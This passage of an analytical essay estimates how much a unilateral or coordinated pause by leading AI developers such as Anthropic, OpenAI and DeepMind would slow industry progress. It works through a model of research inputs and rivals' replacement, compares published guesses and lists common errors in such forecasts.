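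The ceiling holds only if the stop leaves growth unchanged. A developer's exit could lower growth, for instance if lenders cancelled data centres that depended on its rent. Slower growth causes much longer delays. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, to project when AI could do software tasks that take a person a month. In their projection, AI would succeed at half of these tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the old trend implied.

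Their model doesn't account for AI speeding up research without more chips, which may already be happening. They relied on a steady trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length now doubles roughly every four months. An analyst who thinks AI will soon do most of the research should give more weight to chips and be wary of any delay projected beyond a year or two.

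### How published guesses compare

The boldest guess about delay comes from a forum discussion in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. One participant thinks it plausible that artificial general intelligence would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped. The participant believes that other companies are mostly imitating these three, following their lead or pursuing dead ends, and cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence. Many people had tried similar experiments, but the rest of the industry put serious resources into reasoning models only after OpenAI released one.

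The worked method can produce a delay of five to ten years without assuming that the other companies are incompetent. The three held about 74 per cent of the five American developers' chips at the end of 2025. If the three kept all their chips and staff, research input would fall to 0.26 of its previous level. Raising 0.26 to the power of 0.6 gives a pace of 45 per cent of the previous one. Four years' work would then take about nine years, and eight years' work about 18. A delay of five to ten years is therefore reasonable for a capability that was four to eight years away, as long as the pace depends on the level of inputs and not on their growth. For a capability two years away, the delay would be about two and a half years.

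The guess also depends on what the three companies do with their chips and staff. If they closed and released both on the terms of the worked example, four years' work would take only about nine months longer. Meta and SpaceXAI would have to nearly triple their research at once, which is hard to believe, but the example shows that "stopped" is too vague for a forecast of this kind.

Others in the discussion disagree about what would happen if Anthropic alone stopped. One expects that other companies would simply continue, which means a q of 0 in the worked method. Another replies that nobody has recently shut down a business worth billions over a threat of extinction, and that doing so would frighten rivals' employees and the public, which amounts to predicting a negative q. A contributor to *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* also implies a slightly negative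 q by saying that Anthropic's presence pushes OpenAI to release products with less care.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues for a verifiable three-month pause, during which Anthropic would work on safety research. It predicts "enormous pressure" on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, while a critic in the comments thinks a global pause is very unlikely. If the developer in the worked example paused alone for three months, the industry would lose about 0.4 months of progress, compared with about 1.7 if all three leaders paused. A one-in-ten chance that the other two would join raises the expected loss from 0.4 to about 0.6 months, so the case for such a short pause depends mostly on how likely they are to join. Any lead the developer gave up would add to the delay.

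Anthropic discusses the same question in *When AI builds itself* but gives no figure. It says that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one and would change which company is in front. The worked example supports the comparison. The world would lose 12 months of progress if every frontier developer stopped for a year, but only 1.8 months, less than a sixth of that, if one developer with a quarter of the inputs did. Even so, a delay of 1.8 months a year, plus the loss of any lead, may still be useful to a government trying to finish a set of safety rules.

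### Common errors

A common mistake is to apply a long-run rate to a short pause. In the three-year example, R reaches 39 per cent in the third year, six times its level in the first. A company that used the third-year figure to decide on a three-month pause would overstate replacement, because that figure includes chips its rivals would not yet have ordered. Using the closure's 66 per cent would be worse, since a company that pauses can keep its chips and most of its staff.

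Treating rivals' share of the paused developer's customers as their share of its research can cause an even larger error. If rivals quickly won 80 per cent of the customers, an analyst might put R at 80 per cent and predict a loss of 0.4 months a year. But the rivals would still have replaced only 6 per cent of the missing research, and the loss would be 1.8 months.

Counting the lost lead again every year is also wrong, because over five years it would turn a three-month lead into a fifteen-month delay.

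The most common error is to treat R as 1 because somebody else would continue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that if one company pauses while the rest go on, it could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". An article on the legal website Lawfare says that a single laboratory's pause "would accomplish little". Either could be right about safety, but neither estimates how much more the other companies would do. If the other companies only continued as planned, R would be 0, and with a power of 0.6 the industry in the worked example would lose 1.9 months of progress every year.
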